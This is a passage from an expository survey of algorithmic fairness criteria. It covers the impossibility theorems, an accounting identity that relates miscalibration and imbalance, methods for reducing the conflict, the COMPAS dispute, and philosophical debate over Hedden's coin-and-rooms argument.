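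Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass this standard and still treat a group badly when used to select people. If the groups have different base rates, their error rates will differ. He proposed comparing the number of people selected with the number who would succeed, and requiring the same ratio in each group, with different thresholds if necessary. In the running example, the system flags 500 people in A, where 500 have the trait, and 200 in B, where 320 do, so the ratios are 1 and 0.63.

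This ratio has no common name in computer science, but Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, arrived at it independently and applied it to COMPAS. In ProPublica's file, the tool flagged 2,174 Black defendants and 1,901 were rearrested, while it flagged 854 white defendants and 966 were rearrested. The ratios of flagged to rearrested are 1.14 and 0.88. Removing the surplus reoffenders that Barenstein later found raises them to roughly 1.3 and 1.1 and leaves the gap about as wide. Miconi proved that when base rates differ, the ratios cannot be equal across groups if the error rates are, or if both predictive values are. The abstract exempts only perfect predictors and those that flag everyone or no one, but the proof also assumes that both false positives and false negatives occur. A test that flags half of the people with the trait and nobody else produces no false positives,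 and it has equal error rates and a ratio of one half in both groups.

Also in 1971, Richard Darlington put the rival definitions into a common form, using correlations. A correlation measures the strength of the linear relation between two quantities, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect one. Here r(G, Y) is the correlation between group and outcome, r(S, Y) between score and outcome, and r(G, S) between group and score. Under each definition of fairness, r(G, S) must have a particular value. The last two columns assume that r(G, Y) is 0.2, the value Darlington used for illustration.

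| What fairness requires | Prescribed r(G, S) | Test with r(S, Y) = 0.5 | Test with r(S, Y) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same score have the same average outcome | r(G, Y) / r(S, Y) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Thorndike's ratio is the same in each group | r(G, Y) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People with the same outcome have the same average score | r(G, Y) × r(S, Y) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Scores are unrelated to group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

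The first three definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group, the same two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2016. The fourth agrees with the others only if the outcome is unrelated to group. Darlington pointed out that under the definition in the first row, the worse a test predicts, the more closely its scores may follow group membership and still count as fair. When r(S, Y) is below 0.2, the prescribed correlation is greater than 1, so no test that weak can pass.

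Darlington's result differs slightly from the modern theorem. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that correlations capture the present-day criteria exactly only when the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve, and a yes-or-no outcome does not follow one. But others soon stated the criteria for yes-or-no decisions. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in each group, which Hardt and colleagues later called equal opportunity. Robert Linn described equal positive predictive value that same year. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) was already explaining four models of fair selection to a nontechnical audience. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added equal error rates in 1976.

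The work then stopped. Petersen and Novick argued that criteria of group parity could justify the discrimination they were meant to correct, and that selectors should state openly how much they value each outcome and maximize the total value. Thorndike and Linn had both come to think that choosing among the definitions meant choosing among values, which statistics could not settle. Darlington had noticed that Thorndike's criterion lies midway between its two main rivals, but found this little reassurance because "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody." In 2001, Cole looked back on the whole effort and judged its results disappointing.

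In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking each test taker only against members of the same ethnic group, which brings the groups' selection rates closer together. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that the agency made this change without public debate. Congress banned the method, known as race-norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

### Weakening calibration

Researchers have recently asked whether the conflict depends on the particular criteria in the 2016 theorems. Calibration is an obvious one to question because it requires both that scores mean the same thing in both groups and that they be accurate. Someone might regard only the first requirement as a matter of fairness. A score that exaggerates everyone's risk equally is inaccurate, but it is not obviously unfair to either group.

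*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces calibration with a weaker condition, base rate tracking, which requires only that the average score minus the base rate be the same in each group. Calibrated scores always meet this condition, because their average equals the base rate, but uncalibrated scores can meet it too. For example, suppose that in one group of three people, two have the trait and everyone scores 5/6, while in another group of three, one has the trait and everyone scores 1/2. Both averages are 1/6 above the base rate, so the condition holds, although neither group's scores are calibrated.

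The weaker condition leads to the same place. With x and y as before, the amount by which a group's average score exceeds its base rate is

(1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(x + 1 − y)

Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so the two amounts can be equal only if the base rates are equal or x + 1 − y is zero. The second condition again requires x = 0 and y = 1. A designer who gives up accuracy and keeps only this minimal even-handedness therefore faces the same restriction.

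Stewart and colleagues also consider a ratio version, in which the average score must be the same multiple of the base rate in each group. They state without proof that it leads to the same impossibility, but the claim is false as stated. The test that catches half of the people with the trait and flags nobody else is again a counterexample. If a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0, then in both groups people without the trait average 0, people with it average 0.5, and the overall average is half the base rate. The ratio version needs the further assumption that some people without the trait score above zero.

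### Lengthening the list

A different thought is that the known criteria are simply too few, and that a system could earn the label "fair" by passing a long enough list of them. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite list is long enough. (The title alludes to a game whose players try to catch every creature.)

In the proof, a criterion is any comparison of two groups' averages of some function of people's features, and a very wide class of functions is allowed. For equal selection rates, the function is 1 for people the system flags and 0 for everyone else. The proof represents the difference between the two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion is a direction in that space, and the groups satisfy it if the arrow is perpendicular to that direction. A list of m criteria covers at most m dimensions. If the groups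 satisfy every criterion on the list and their data still differ, the arrow must lie entirely in the dimensions the list leaves out. The arrow's direction is then another criterion, which the groups violate.

For example, suppose a checklist requires groups to have equal average scores and equal selection rates at a threshold of 0.5. In one group, half of the people score 0.3 and half score 0.7. In the other, half score 0.1 and half score 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, and half of each is above the threshold, so the scores meet both requirements. But at a threshold of 0.8, the system selects nobody from the first group and half of the second. Adding that threshold to the checklist would catch this difference, but other pairs of groups could still differ at thresholds not on the checklist. This can happen even when the groups have equal base rates.

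Covering every possible difference between groups takes an infinite list of conditions, such as equal selection rates at every threshold. Smola and Smola use such lists to recover the older theorems. The first list requires the same distribution of scores in both groups. The second requires the same distribution among people who have the trait, and among those who don't. The third requires that, at each score, the same share of people in both groups have the trait. Scores can satisfy any one of these lists. When base rates differ, a score that satisfies the first and second carries no information about the trait, a score that satisfies the second and third must predict the trait perfectly, and no score can satisfy the first and third. The result for the second and third lists does not require scores to be probabilities, so it also covers ratings like COMPAS's 1 to 10 scale.

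The first of these conflicts also limits fair representation learning, a popular technique that aims to remove every trace of group membership from people's data so that any system built on the result is automatically fair. Smola and Smola show that if the transformed data look the same in both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome, the data can no longer help predict that outcome unless the base rates are equal.

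The theorem about finite lists is weaker than its slogan. For flags and a yes-or-no trait, the base rate and the two error rates determine every share in a group's error table, so a short list can cover the whole table. The theorem applies to scores with unlimited possible values and to the features behind them. Even there, it guarantees only that some comparison outside the list will be unequal. Two groups might differ only in how often their members' phone numbers end in 7, and under the theorem that would be a violated criterion, though nobody would have grounds for complaint. Smola and Smola acknowledge that a finite list is enough if the differences that matter belong to a limited class, such as weighted sums of a fixed number of features.

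## How large the conflict is and what reduces it

The proofs show that some fairness criterion must fail when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but not how large the failure is. The size matters because few people would object to a gap of half a percentage point. Recent studies measure the conflict and test several ways to reduce it.

### An accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, start from a score that is globally calibrated: among all the people who score s, counting both groups together, a share s have the trait. Within one group, the scores may still be too high or too low. For a yes-or-no trait, they prove that

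weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = MSE × D

Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' rates of the trait among people with the same score. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (S − Y)² over everyone. D is group A's share of the people with the trait minus its share of the people without it.

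In the running example, a person who scores 0.8 has the trait with probability 0.8, so the squared error averages 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A score of 0.2 gives the same average. Group A has 500 of the 820 people with the trait (61.0%) and 500 of the 1,180 without it (42.4%), so D is 0.610 − 0.424 = 0.186. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. Here it is 0.16 × 0.186 = 0.0298.

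Each gap on the left is weighted by q × a(1 − a), where q is the share of the population in that set of people and a is A's share of the set. The weight is largest for big sets in which both groups are well represented.

| Compared among | Quantity | Gap, A minus B | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without the trait | average score | 0.085 | 0.144 | 0.0122 |
| People with the trait | average score | 0.18 | 0.098 | 0.0176 |
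| People who score 0.8 | share with the trait | 0 | 0.071 | 0 |
| People who score 0.2 | share with the trait | 0 | 0.154 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.0298 |

The proof uses covariance, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. Let G be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. If we sort people into bins, the covariance of G with any quantity is the average covariance inside the bins plus the covariance between the bins' averages. Inside a bin, the covariance is a(1 − a) times the gap between the two groups' averages, which is where the weights come from.

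Sort people by score first. Global calibration makes the average outcome in each bin equal to the score, so

Cov(G, Y) = weighted miscalibration + Cov(G, S)

Now sort them by outcome, which gives only two bins. Let p be the overall base rate, and let x and y be the average scores of people without and with the trait, this time for both groups together. The covariance between the two bins' averages is p(1 − p) × D × (y − x), so

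Cov(G, S) = weighted imbalance + p(1 − p) × D × (y − x)

By the same formula, Cov(G, Y) is p(1 − p) × D. Combining the three equations gives

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = p(1 − p)(1 − y + x) × D

We still need to show that the factor in front of D is the mean squared error. Because Y is 0 or 1, the mean squared error is the average of Y − 2SY + S². Calibration makes the averages of S² and SY both equal to py, so the mean squared error is p(1 − y). Calibration also makes the average score equal to p, so (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). Substituting this into p(1 − p)(1 − y + x) also gives p(1 − y).

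The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows from this identity. If every gap is zero, then either the mean squared error is zero, which means perfect prediction, or D is zero, which means equal base rates. The identity also covers cases where prediction is imperfect and base rates differ. A designer who changes the scores without changing their accuracy can only move unfairness from one row of the table to another.

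### The COMPAS dispute as a division of one total

Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for flags. It treats a flag as a score equal to the share of all flagged people who have the trait, and treats the absence of a flag in the same way. Applied to ProPublica's error table, it gives a mean squared error of 0.2262 and a D of 0.1163, for a total of 0.0263:

| Compared among | Share who | Black defendants | White defendants | Contribution |
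|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | were rearrested | 63% | 59% | 0.0038 |
| Not flagged | were rearrested | 35% | 29% | 0.0078 |
| Rearrested | had a flag | 72% | 52% | 0.0062 |
| Not rearrested | had a flag | 45% | 23% | 0.0085 |

Northpointe's comparison, in the first row, accounts for about 15% of the total. ProPublica's two comparisons account for 56%. The rest comes from defendants COMPAS did not flag, among whom Black defendants were rearrested more often. These figures are approximate because they use the file that still contains the surplus reoffenders Barenstein identified.

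The percentages do not show who was right, because the weights come from the algebra and depend on how many people are in each set, not on how much a mistake harms them. Someone who thinks that jailing a harmless person is ten times as bad as releasing a dangerous one would weight the rows quite differently. Elzayn and Goldin describe their mathematical identity as a constraint on what is possible and leave the choice among the options to others.

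### More accurate predictions

The total is proportional to the mean squared error, so better prediction reduces both. Suppose new features let the designers give everyone in A and B a calibrated score of 0.9 or 0.1 instead of 0.8 or 0.2. The mean squared error falls to 0.09 and the total to 0.0167. The gap in average scores falls from 0.085 to 0.048 among people without the trait, and from 0.18 to 0.10 among people with it. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, although researchers have often presented them as conflicting.

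That conclusion holds for the total but not for every person's complaint, because the identity adds positive and negative gaps, which can offset each other. Suppose the new features help only with A. People with the trait then average 0.82 in A and still 0.50 in B, so their gap grows from 0.18 to 0.32. People without the trait average 0.18 in A and 0.235 in B, so their gap is now −0.055. This offsets part of the positive gap, so the total falls from 0.0298 to 0.0233 even though the larger gap has almost doubled. If a flag brings care, people in B who need it are now further behind those in A. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that such offsets may be ethically unacceptable, and suggest that a regulator could instead minimize the largest gap or the sum of the gaps' absolute values.

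They tested the identity on ProPublica's records by training four standard kinds of model to predict rearrest within two years, without using race, and gradually adding features. As the predictions improved, the total fell along the line given by the identity. This was guaranteed, apart from sampling error, so how the total was divided is more informative. The shares of miscalibration and imbalance shifted as features were added, and sometimes changed sign.

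Elzayn and Goldin then tried fairness methods from two widely used software packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another. They also tended to make predictions less accurate, which raised the total. Elzayn and Goldin also trained a model with a penalty for imbalance. As the penalty grew, imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total rose. When the penalty covered only the people who were rearrested, the gap among the others reversed direction. On some of their other datasets, which concern income, credit and bank marketing, the same penalty improved balance for both sets of people.

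### Forcing equal error rates

A designer who cannot improve the predictions may still require equal error rates. Hardt and colleagues showed how to impose them on a finished score without retraining the model. Their method sets a separate threshold for each group. If no pair of thresholds gives matching rates, it decides some cases at random.

In the running example, the system flags too many people in A and too few in B for the rates to match. Let it flag a share a of the high scorers in A and nobody else there. In B, let it flag every high scorer and a share b of the low scorers. The two groups have equal error rates if

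0.8a = 0.5 + 0.5b (people with the trait)

0.2a = 0.059 + 0.941b (people without the trait)

The solution is a = 0.676 and b = 0.081, so the system randomly flags about 68% of the high scorers in A and about 8% of the low scorers in B.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 338 | 200 | 265 |
| Flagged without the trait | 100 | 68 | 40 | 92 |
| Unflagged with the trait | 100 | 230 | 160 | 147 |
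| False positive rate | 20% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 46% | 50% | 46% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |

Total errors rise from 400 to about 536. No rule using only these scores and group membership can equalize both rates with fewer errors. If a flag means a place in a care program, 130 people in A who need care lose their places, and 13 people in B who need it gain one. If a flag means jail, the system wrongly jails 32 fewer people in A and 52 more in B. Those 52 people have low scores, and the system flags them only because a lottery picked them.

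Hardt and colleagues used about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much fairness criteria would cost a hypothetical lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of repaying. With one threshold for everybody, the lender earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit. Equal opportunity, which equalizes approval rates only among people who would repay, left it with 92.8%, equalized odds with 80.2% and equal selection rates with 69.8%. The scores predicted default better for white borrowers than for the other groups. Equalized odds prevents the lender from using that extra accuracy, which made it slightly harder for creditworthy people in every group to get a loan.

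These costs are probably higher than a real lender would face. Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulting if they failed to pay at least one of their debts, because a common outcome illustrates the differences better. At the usual cut-off for a good loan, 18% of people defaulted on at least one debt, but only about 2% defaulted on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues also defend placing the cost on the lender, who can pay for better data, instead of on applicants, who cannot. They recommend collecting better data before adjusting thresholds.

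Thresholds that equalize groups in old records may not do so for new people. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) used Fairlearn to set such thresholds in eight evaluations, on subjects ranging from bar exams to farm loans. Where the groups' selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, the method reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. It also reduced the disparity in the other five when Narla either left out very small groups or set the thresholds on separate data. Where the rates had differed by less than 5 points, the method made the disparity worse in 3 of 4 combinations. Four cases are too few to establish a rule about small gaps, but a designer who adjusts thresholds to remove a small gap risks fitting them to chance variation in the data.

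### Tolerating small gaps

Exact equality is a strict requirement that regulators rarely impose. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values each differ between groups by a few percentage points. They divided each rate into one-point steps and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. Base rates near 50% allowed the most combinations.

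This is consistent with the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. Their bound rules out useful scores for A and B when the error is 1%. When the error is 5%, the bound rises to 0.32, well above the 0.18 difference in base rates, so it no longer rules out any scores.

In fact, A and B can meet all three of the relaxed conditions. Suppose the system flags 65% of the high scorers in A, all the high scorers in B and 18 of the 800 low scorers in B:

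| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 13% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 75% |
| Unflagged people who have the trait | 36% | 20% |

The gaps in the first three rows are within 5 points, but the system makes about 516 errors, only 20 fewer than with exactly equal error rates and 116 more than with no constraint. The last row shows a new gap of 16 points in the share of unflagged people who have the trait, which was 20% in both groups before the change. Bell and colleagues do not constrain this figure, so a system can satisfy their conditions partly by moving the difference to unflagged people. The same tolerance also allows a larger relative difference when mistakes are rare. If the false positive rates are 13% and 8%, one group's rate is about 1.6 times the other's, but if they are 6% and 1%, it is six times the other's.

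Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets, covering Ukrainian and Portuguese students, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients and American census respondents. They tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups. In 29 of them, there was at least one selection size at which some set of people satisfied all three conditions.

The size of the gap in base rates does not fully explain the three failures. In one Ukrainian test, the base rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys, and no selection worked. In the New York test of commute times, base rates differed by as much as 21 points between racial groups but were closer to 50%, and selecting 5% to 55% of people worked. Small selections were generally easier, which is encouraging for programs that can help only a few people.

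However, the search used the true outcomes, data on who had the trait, to pick people, and it was set to include enough mistakes to keep the positive predictive value at 70% or less. Bell and colleagues reason that if such a set exists, a model that selects it also exists, since a model could be a list of the chosen people. But a bank or a school needs a model that works before the outcomes are known, using whatever features are available. The experiment therefore shows that the arithmetic allows a fair selection, but finding one in practice is still a problem, which Bell and colleagues name as the next step.

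### Calibration with one error constraint

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) studies another approach, which keeps calibration exact and gives up one of the two balance conditions. For example, a court that cares mainly about people who will not reoffend might require, besides calibration, only that these people have the same average score in each group.

For calibrated scores, better prediction within a group lowers the average score of people without the trait and raises that of people with it. If the designers have already made the best predictions they can for both groups, the only way to close a gap between the groups' averages is to make predictions worse for the group with the smaller errors. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information, replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The scores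 stay calibrated, and the designers can adjust the share of scores they replace until the averages match.

In the running example, people without the trait have an average score of 0.32 in A and 0.235 in B, so the predictions for B must get worse to equalize the averages. They match only when everyone in B receives a score of 0.32, the base rate in B, and the system can then no longer distinguish between any two members of B. This doubles the gap between the groups' averages among people with the trait, from 0.18 to 0.36, and raises the accounting total from 0.0298 to 0.0351. Equalizing the averages for people with the trait instead, by giving everyone in A a score of 0.5, raises the total to 0.0381.

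Even this was impossible with COMPAS, where Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalize the average scores of Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. Giving every white defendant the white base rate as a score would not have raised the white average enough. On census data about income, the method equalized one kind of error for men and women but widened the gap in the other. It worked well only in predicting heart disease for middle-aged people and seniors. There, it had to equalize a weighted sum of both kinds of error, with a missed case counting three times as much as a false alarm, and the two groups' sums were already close.

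Pleiss and colleagues themselves object to the method. It helps nobody in the group with larger errors, and it denies randomly chosen members of the other group an accurate score. A different method might spread the burden more evenly within that second group, but they prove that none can produce fewer errors while keeping the scores calibrated. They suggest that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to combine weakened versions of both.

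### Calibrated scores with equal error rates for flags

The theorem for scores and the theorem for flags each apply several criteria to the same output. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) divide the criteria between scores and flags. They require the scores to be calibrated within groups, and the flags a user gets by applying one threshold to everyone to have equal error rates.

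A set of flags can come from calibrated scores with a threshold c if and only if, in each group, at least a share c of the flagged people have the trait and less than a share c of the unflagged people do. The condition is necessary because calibrated scores average to the share of people who have the trait, and flagged people all score at least c while unflagged people all score below it. It is sufficient because designers can give all flagged people in a group one score, equal to the share of them who have the trait, and do the same for the unflagged.

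The flags from the randomizing method pass this test at a threshold of 0.5. In A, 80% of flagged people and 35% of unflagged people have the trait, and in B the figures are 65% and 20%. The designers therefore replace each person's old score with the matching rate, such as 0.80 for a flagged person in A. The new scores are calibrated in both groups, and flagging everyone with a score of 0.5 or above gives a false positive rate of 13.5% and a false negative rate of 46% in each group.

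Balance still fails, as the theorem requires. Average scores are now 0.147 higher in A than in B, both among people with the trait and among people without it. The accounting total has risen to 0.0355 because the new scores are less accurate. Positive predictive values also remain unequal, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge, so a flagged member of A is more likely to have the trait than a flagged member of B.

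The solution also depends on the threshold. A judge who uses 0.7 would flag people in A and nobody in B. For these two groups, calibrated scores can give equal error rates only at thresholds between about 0.35 and 0.65, unless the system flags everyone or no one. More informative features widen this range. The designers need to know which threshold users will apply, at least to within a narrow range.

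Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the COMPAS scores, using a threshold of 0.54 to match ProPublica's analysis. They eliminated the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found the two goals incompatible on COMPAS because they required equal average scores, while Reich and Vijaykumar required equal error rates only at one threshold.

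Their second test concerned lending. From a national survey with more than 1,800 facts about each household, they predicted whether people would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. They compared people who had more than a secondary education with people who did not, and asked only that creditworthy people in both groups have the same chance of a loan:

| Method | Creditworthy people approved, more education | Creditworthy people approved, less education | Lender's loss |
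|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate scores | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated scores with equal approval | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features left out | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equal approval cost the lender about 3%. Leaving out sensitive features, a common practice that many people would call neutral, cost the lender about 14%. It also made loans harder to get for creditworthy people in both groups and left a gap between the groups.

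### Outcomes with more than two values

The proofs assume a yes-or-no trait, but many outcomes are amounts, such as the cost of a person's care or the size of an unpaid debt. With as few as three possible outcomes, equal selection rates can coexist with equal treatment of people who have the same outcome. Elzayn and Goldin show that calibration and balance can coexist too.

In their example, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system's only information is whether a person is in the lower or the upper half. It predicts 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper, which are the correct averages. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half its members' outcomes are distributed like everyone else's. The two groups are the same size, and their average outcomes are 0.70 and 0.30. Every criterion still holds, even though the predictions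 are far from perfect. People with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction.

The general version of the identity explains why. In this version, the total is the covariance, across outcomes, between a group's share of the people with each outcome and the average prediction error for those people. In the example, the group's share is constant within each half while the errors run from −0.25 to 0.25, so the errors cancel. They cannot cancel this way when there are only two outcomes. However, the total is also less closely tied to accuracy in the general version, since better predictions can make it larger.

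Few real predictors are likely to have this structure. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility still holds if a group's share steadily rises or falls with the outcome and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. The example avoids the impossibility because its prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint. Ordinary statistical models tend to pull predictions toward the average, which usually prevents such jumps.

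The conflict also returns when someone turns the amount into a yes-or-no question. Suppose a hospital wants to know only whose outcome will exceed 0.75. Half the people in the upper half will exceed it, so their calibrated score is 0.5. Nobody in the lower half will, so their score is 0. Among people whose outcome will not exceed 0.75, the average score is 0.41 in the first group and 0.03 in the second.

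### Behavior that responds to the rule

All these approaches take the base rates as given. Sometimes the rule can change them, because people decide whether to pay a tax or follow a regulation partly based on what they expect to happen to them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use this effect to make the base rates equal, which is an exception the theorems allow.

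In their model, the trait is compliance with some requirement, and a flag is a favorable decision, such as approval or freedom from an audit. Each person knows the cost c of complying, which varies from person to person and can be negative for people who would rather comply anyway. A favorable decision is worth r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. A person who complies gets the favorable decision with probability TPR, the share of compliers whom the system flags, and a person who does not comply gets it with probability FPR. People therefore comply if

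c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are below that amount. The designer first equalizes the error rates by randomizing, much as Hardt and colleagues do, so TPR − FPR is the same in both groups. The designer then adjusts r separately for each group until the same share of each complies. With equal base rates and equal error rates, the two groups have identical error tables and therefore equal positive predictive values.

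The groups may now face different consequences for the same decision. Suppose the cost of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centered on 0 in the first and on 1 in the second. Without any incentive, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second would comply. If TPR − FPR is 0.5, stakes of 2 for the first group and 4 for the second bring both to 84%, so a favorable decision must be worth twice as much to members of the second group. Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable whenever one group faces higher costs across the whole range, which is a common way to represent structural disadvantage.

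Equal stakes can give both groups the same base rate if their cost curves cross. Suppose the first group's costs are centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second group's on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. In each group, 84% of people have costs below 2, so a common value of r that makes r × (TPR − FPR) equal to 2 gives both groups that base rate. But if the second group's costs are centered on −1, the curves cross at −2. Equalizing base rates with equal stakes then requires an undesirable rule that penalizes compliance, lowering it from 50% in the first group and 84% in the second to 16% in both.

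Institutions already vary the consequences of some decisions, and Penn and Patty give the examples of fines that rise with income and means-tested benefits. They do not recommend unequal stakes in general, and they note that such stakes raise legal and moral questions that cannot be answered within the model. A designer would also need to know how costs are distributed in each group, although individual costs are private in the model. The approach suits tax compliance, regulation and eligibility for benefits. It cannot help when the trait is a medical condition or something a person has already done, because incentives cannot change those.

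## Whether fairness requires any of these criteria

The theorems prove that designers cannot meet certain criteria together. This is a moral conflict only if fairness requires each of those criteria. Some scholars read the theorems as proof that race neutrality is unattainable, but philosophers have mostly asked the prior question of whether fairness requires the criteria at all.

### People, coins and rooms

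The best-known answer comes from Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, who argues that fairness requires at most one of the criteria, calibration within groups. He considers one kind of unfairness, in which a system is unfair to a person because of the group that person belongs to. His argument has three steps:

1. If fairness requires a criterion, no perfectly fair system can violate it.
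2. A certain system for predicting coin tosses is perfectly fair.
3. That system can violate ten of the eleven criteria that researchers have proposed, all except calibration within groups.

The first step is a matter of logic, so the argument depends on the coin example. Each person receives a random weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The trait being predicted is whether a person's coin lands heads. The system uses the label as the score and flags everyone who scores above 0.5.

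Suppose the first room has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. The second has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels predict, each room has 10 people whose coins land heads, and the system produces these figures:

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average score, people with heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
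| Average score, people with tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| People flagged per person with heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

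Every row except the base rate shows a criterion that fails. Calibration holds because each score is the coin's true chance of landing heads. The theorems depend on unequal base rates, but the base rates here are equal, so they cannot explain the failures. The criteria fail because the coins' chances of landing heads are further from one half in the first room than in the second.

Hedden thinks it is clear that nobody here is treated unfairly because of their room. The system ignores the room, the label is the right thing to consider, and the room neither causes nor explains the label. No other method could be expected to predict as well.

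He then gives an example without coins, which applies to any system that scores loan applicants by their real probability of defaulting. Past injustice has shaped the applicants' lives, and they are sorted into two rooms at random. The system can again violate the same criteria, but despite the background injustice, it does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

Hedden's positive argument for calibration is that if a score of 0.7 corresponds to different probabilities in two groups, anyone who uses it has to draw different conclusions about people with the same score, depending on their group. He would keep calibration even if that required using group membership as an input. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in the first room has a 0.1 chance of heads and each coin in the second has a 0.3 chance. Then the only calibrated scores are 0.1 for the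 first room and 0.3 for the second.

### Replies to the coin argument

One objection is that nothing important depends on a coin toss. Hedden answers that even if the system handed out rewards and penalties based on the predictions and the tosses, there would still be no unfairness between the rooms.

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher reports another objection, from Viganò and three colleagues, that people differ from coins in how they are assessed. A coin's label describes that coin, while a person's risk score is based on records of other people. On this view, the criteria apply only to predictions based on other cases. Fleisher responds with a version of the example in which the coins come from factory runs, every coin in a run has the same weighting, and the labels record how earlier coins from the same run landed. The predictions are used to decide who gets a scarce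 good that society has chosen to distribute by lottery. This system's predictions about each coin are based on other coins, and it still seems fair.

Coins from the same run are identical, but borrowers with the same score are not, and Fleisher's repair does not account for this difference. Some of these borrowers will repay and others will not, and better features might tell them apart. If a designer picks features that do this well for one group and badly for another, the second group will have more borderline cases and more errors, and its members could reasonably object. Hedden rules this out by assuming that no system could predict better.

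Defenders of equal error rates can also dispute what counts as an error. Suppose a coin labeled 0.75 lands tails. That flag counts as a false positive in the table, although the system judged the coin correctly. If the trait that matters is having a coin that favors heads, the system classifies all 40 people correctly, and both rooms have error rates of zero. The coin example therefore does not refute a version of equal error rates that compares people by their real dispositions.

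Grant defended a revised version of equalized odds in 2023. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem that Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness." Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor applicant who would repay a loan has trouble proving it. Nobody in the two-room example has this problem, because every coin is accurately labeled. But an auditor cannot observe people's dispositions. Court records show who was arrested again, but they don't distinguish a bad judgment from a good one that turned out badly.

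The gaps between the rooms also differ in pattern from those in the COMPAS data. People in the first room get flagged more often than people in the second if their coins land heads and less often if their coins land tails, which means only that the predictions are better for the first room. COMPAS flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants, both among those who were rearrested and among those who were not. A critic could stop requiring exact equality and object only to gaps that run in the same direction for both outcomes.

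Hedden's method can produce that pattern too. If the first room has 500 coins labeled 0.8 and 500 labeled 0.2, and the second has 200 and 800, the error table matches the one for groups A and B. The first room has more flags for both outcomes, yet nobody seems to have suffered because of their room. But random sorting would almost never make two rooms of 1,000 people so different. Everyone also had the same chance of landing in either room before the sorting, which may be part of why the result looks harmless. Race differs in this respect, because it is not randomly assigned to adults whose lives have already taken shape.

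Hedden grants that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence people's features. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. That is correct if the criterion is supposed to hold for all groups. Lazar and Stone make a more limited claim, that a model is unfair if it predicts less accurately for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Their claim depends on the history of actual groups, so an example about rooms cannot refute it.

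### Leveling down

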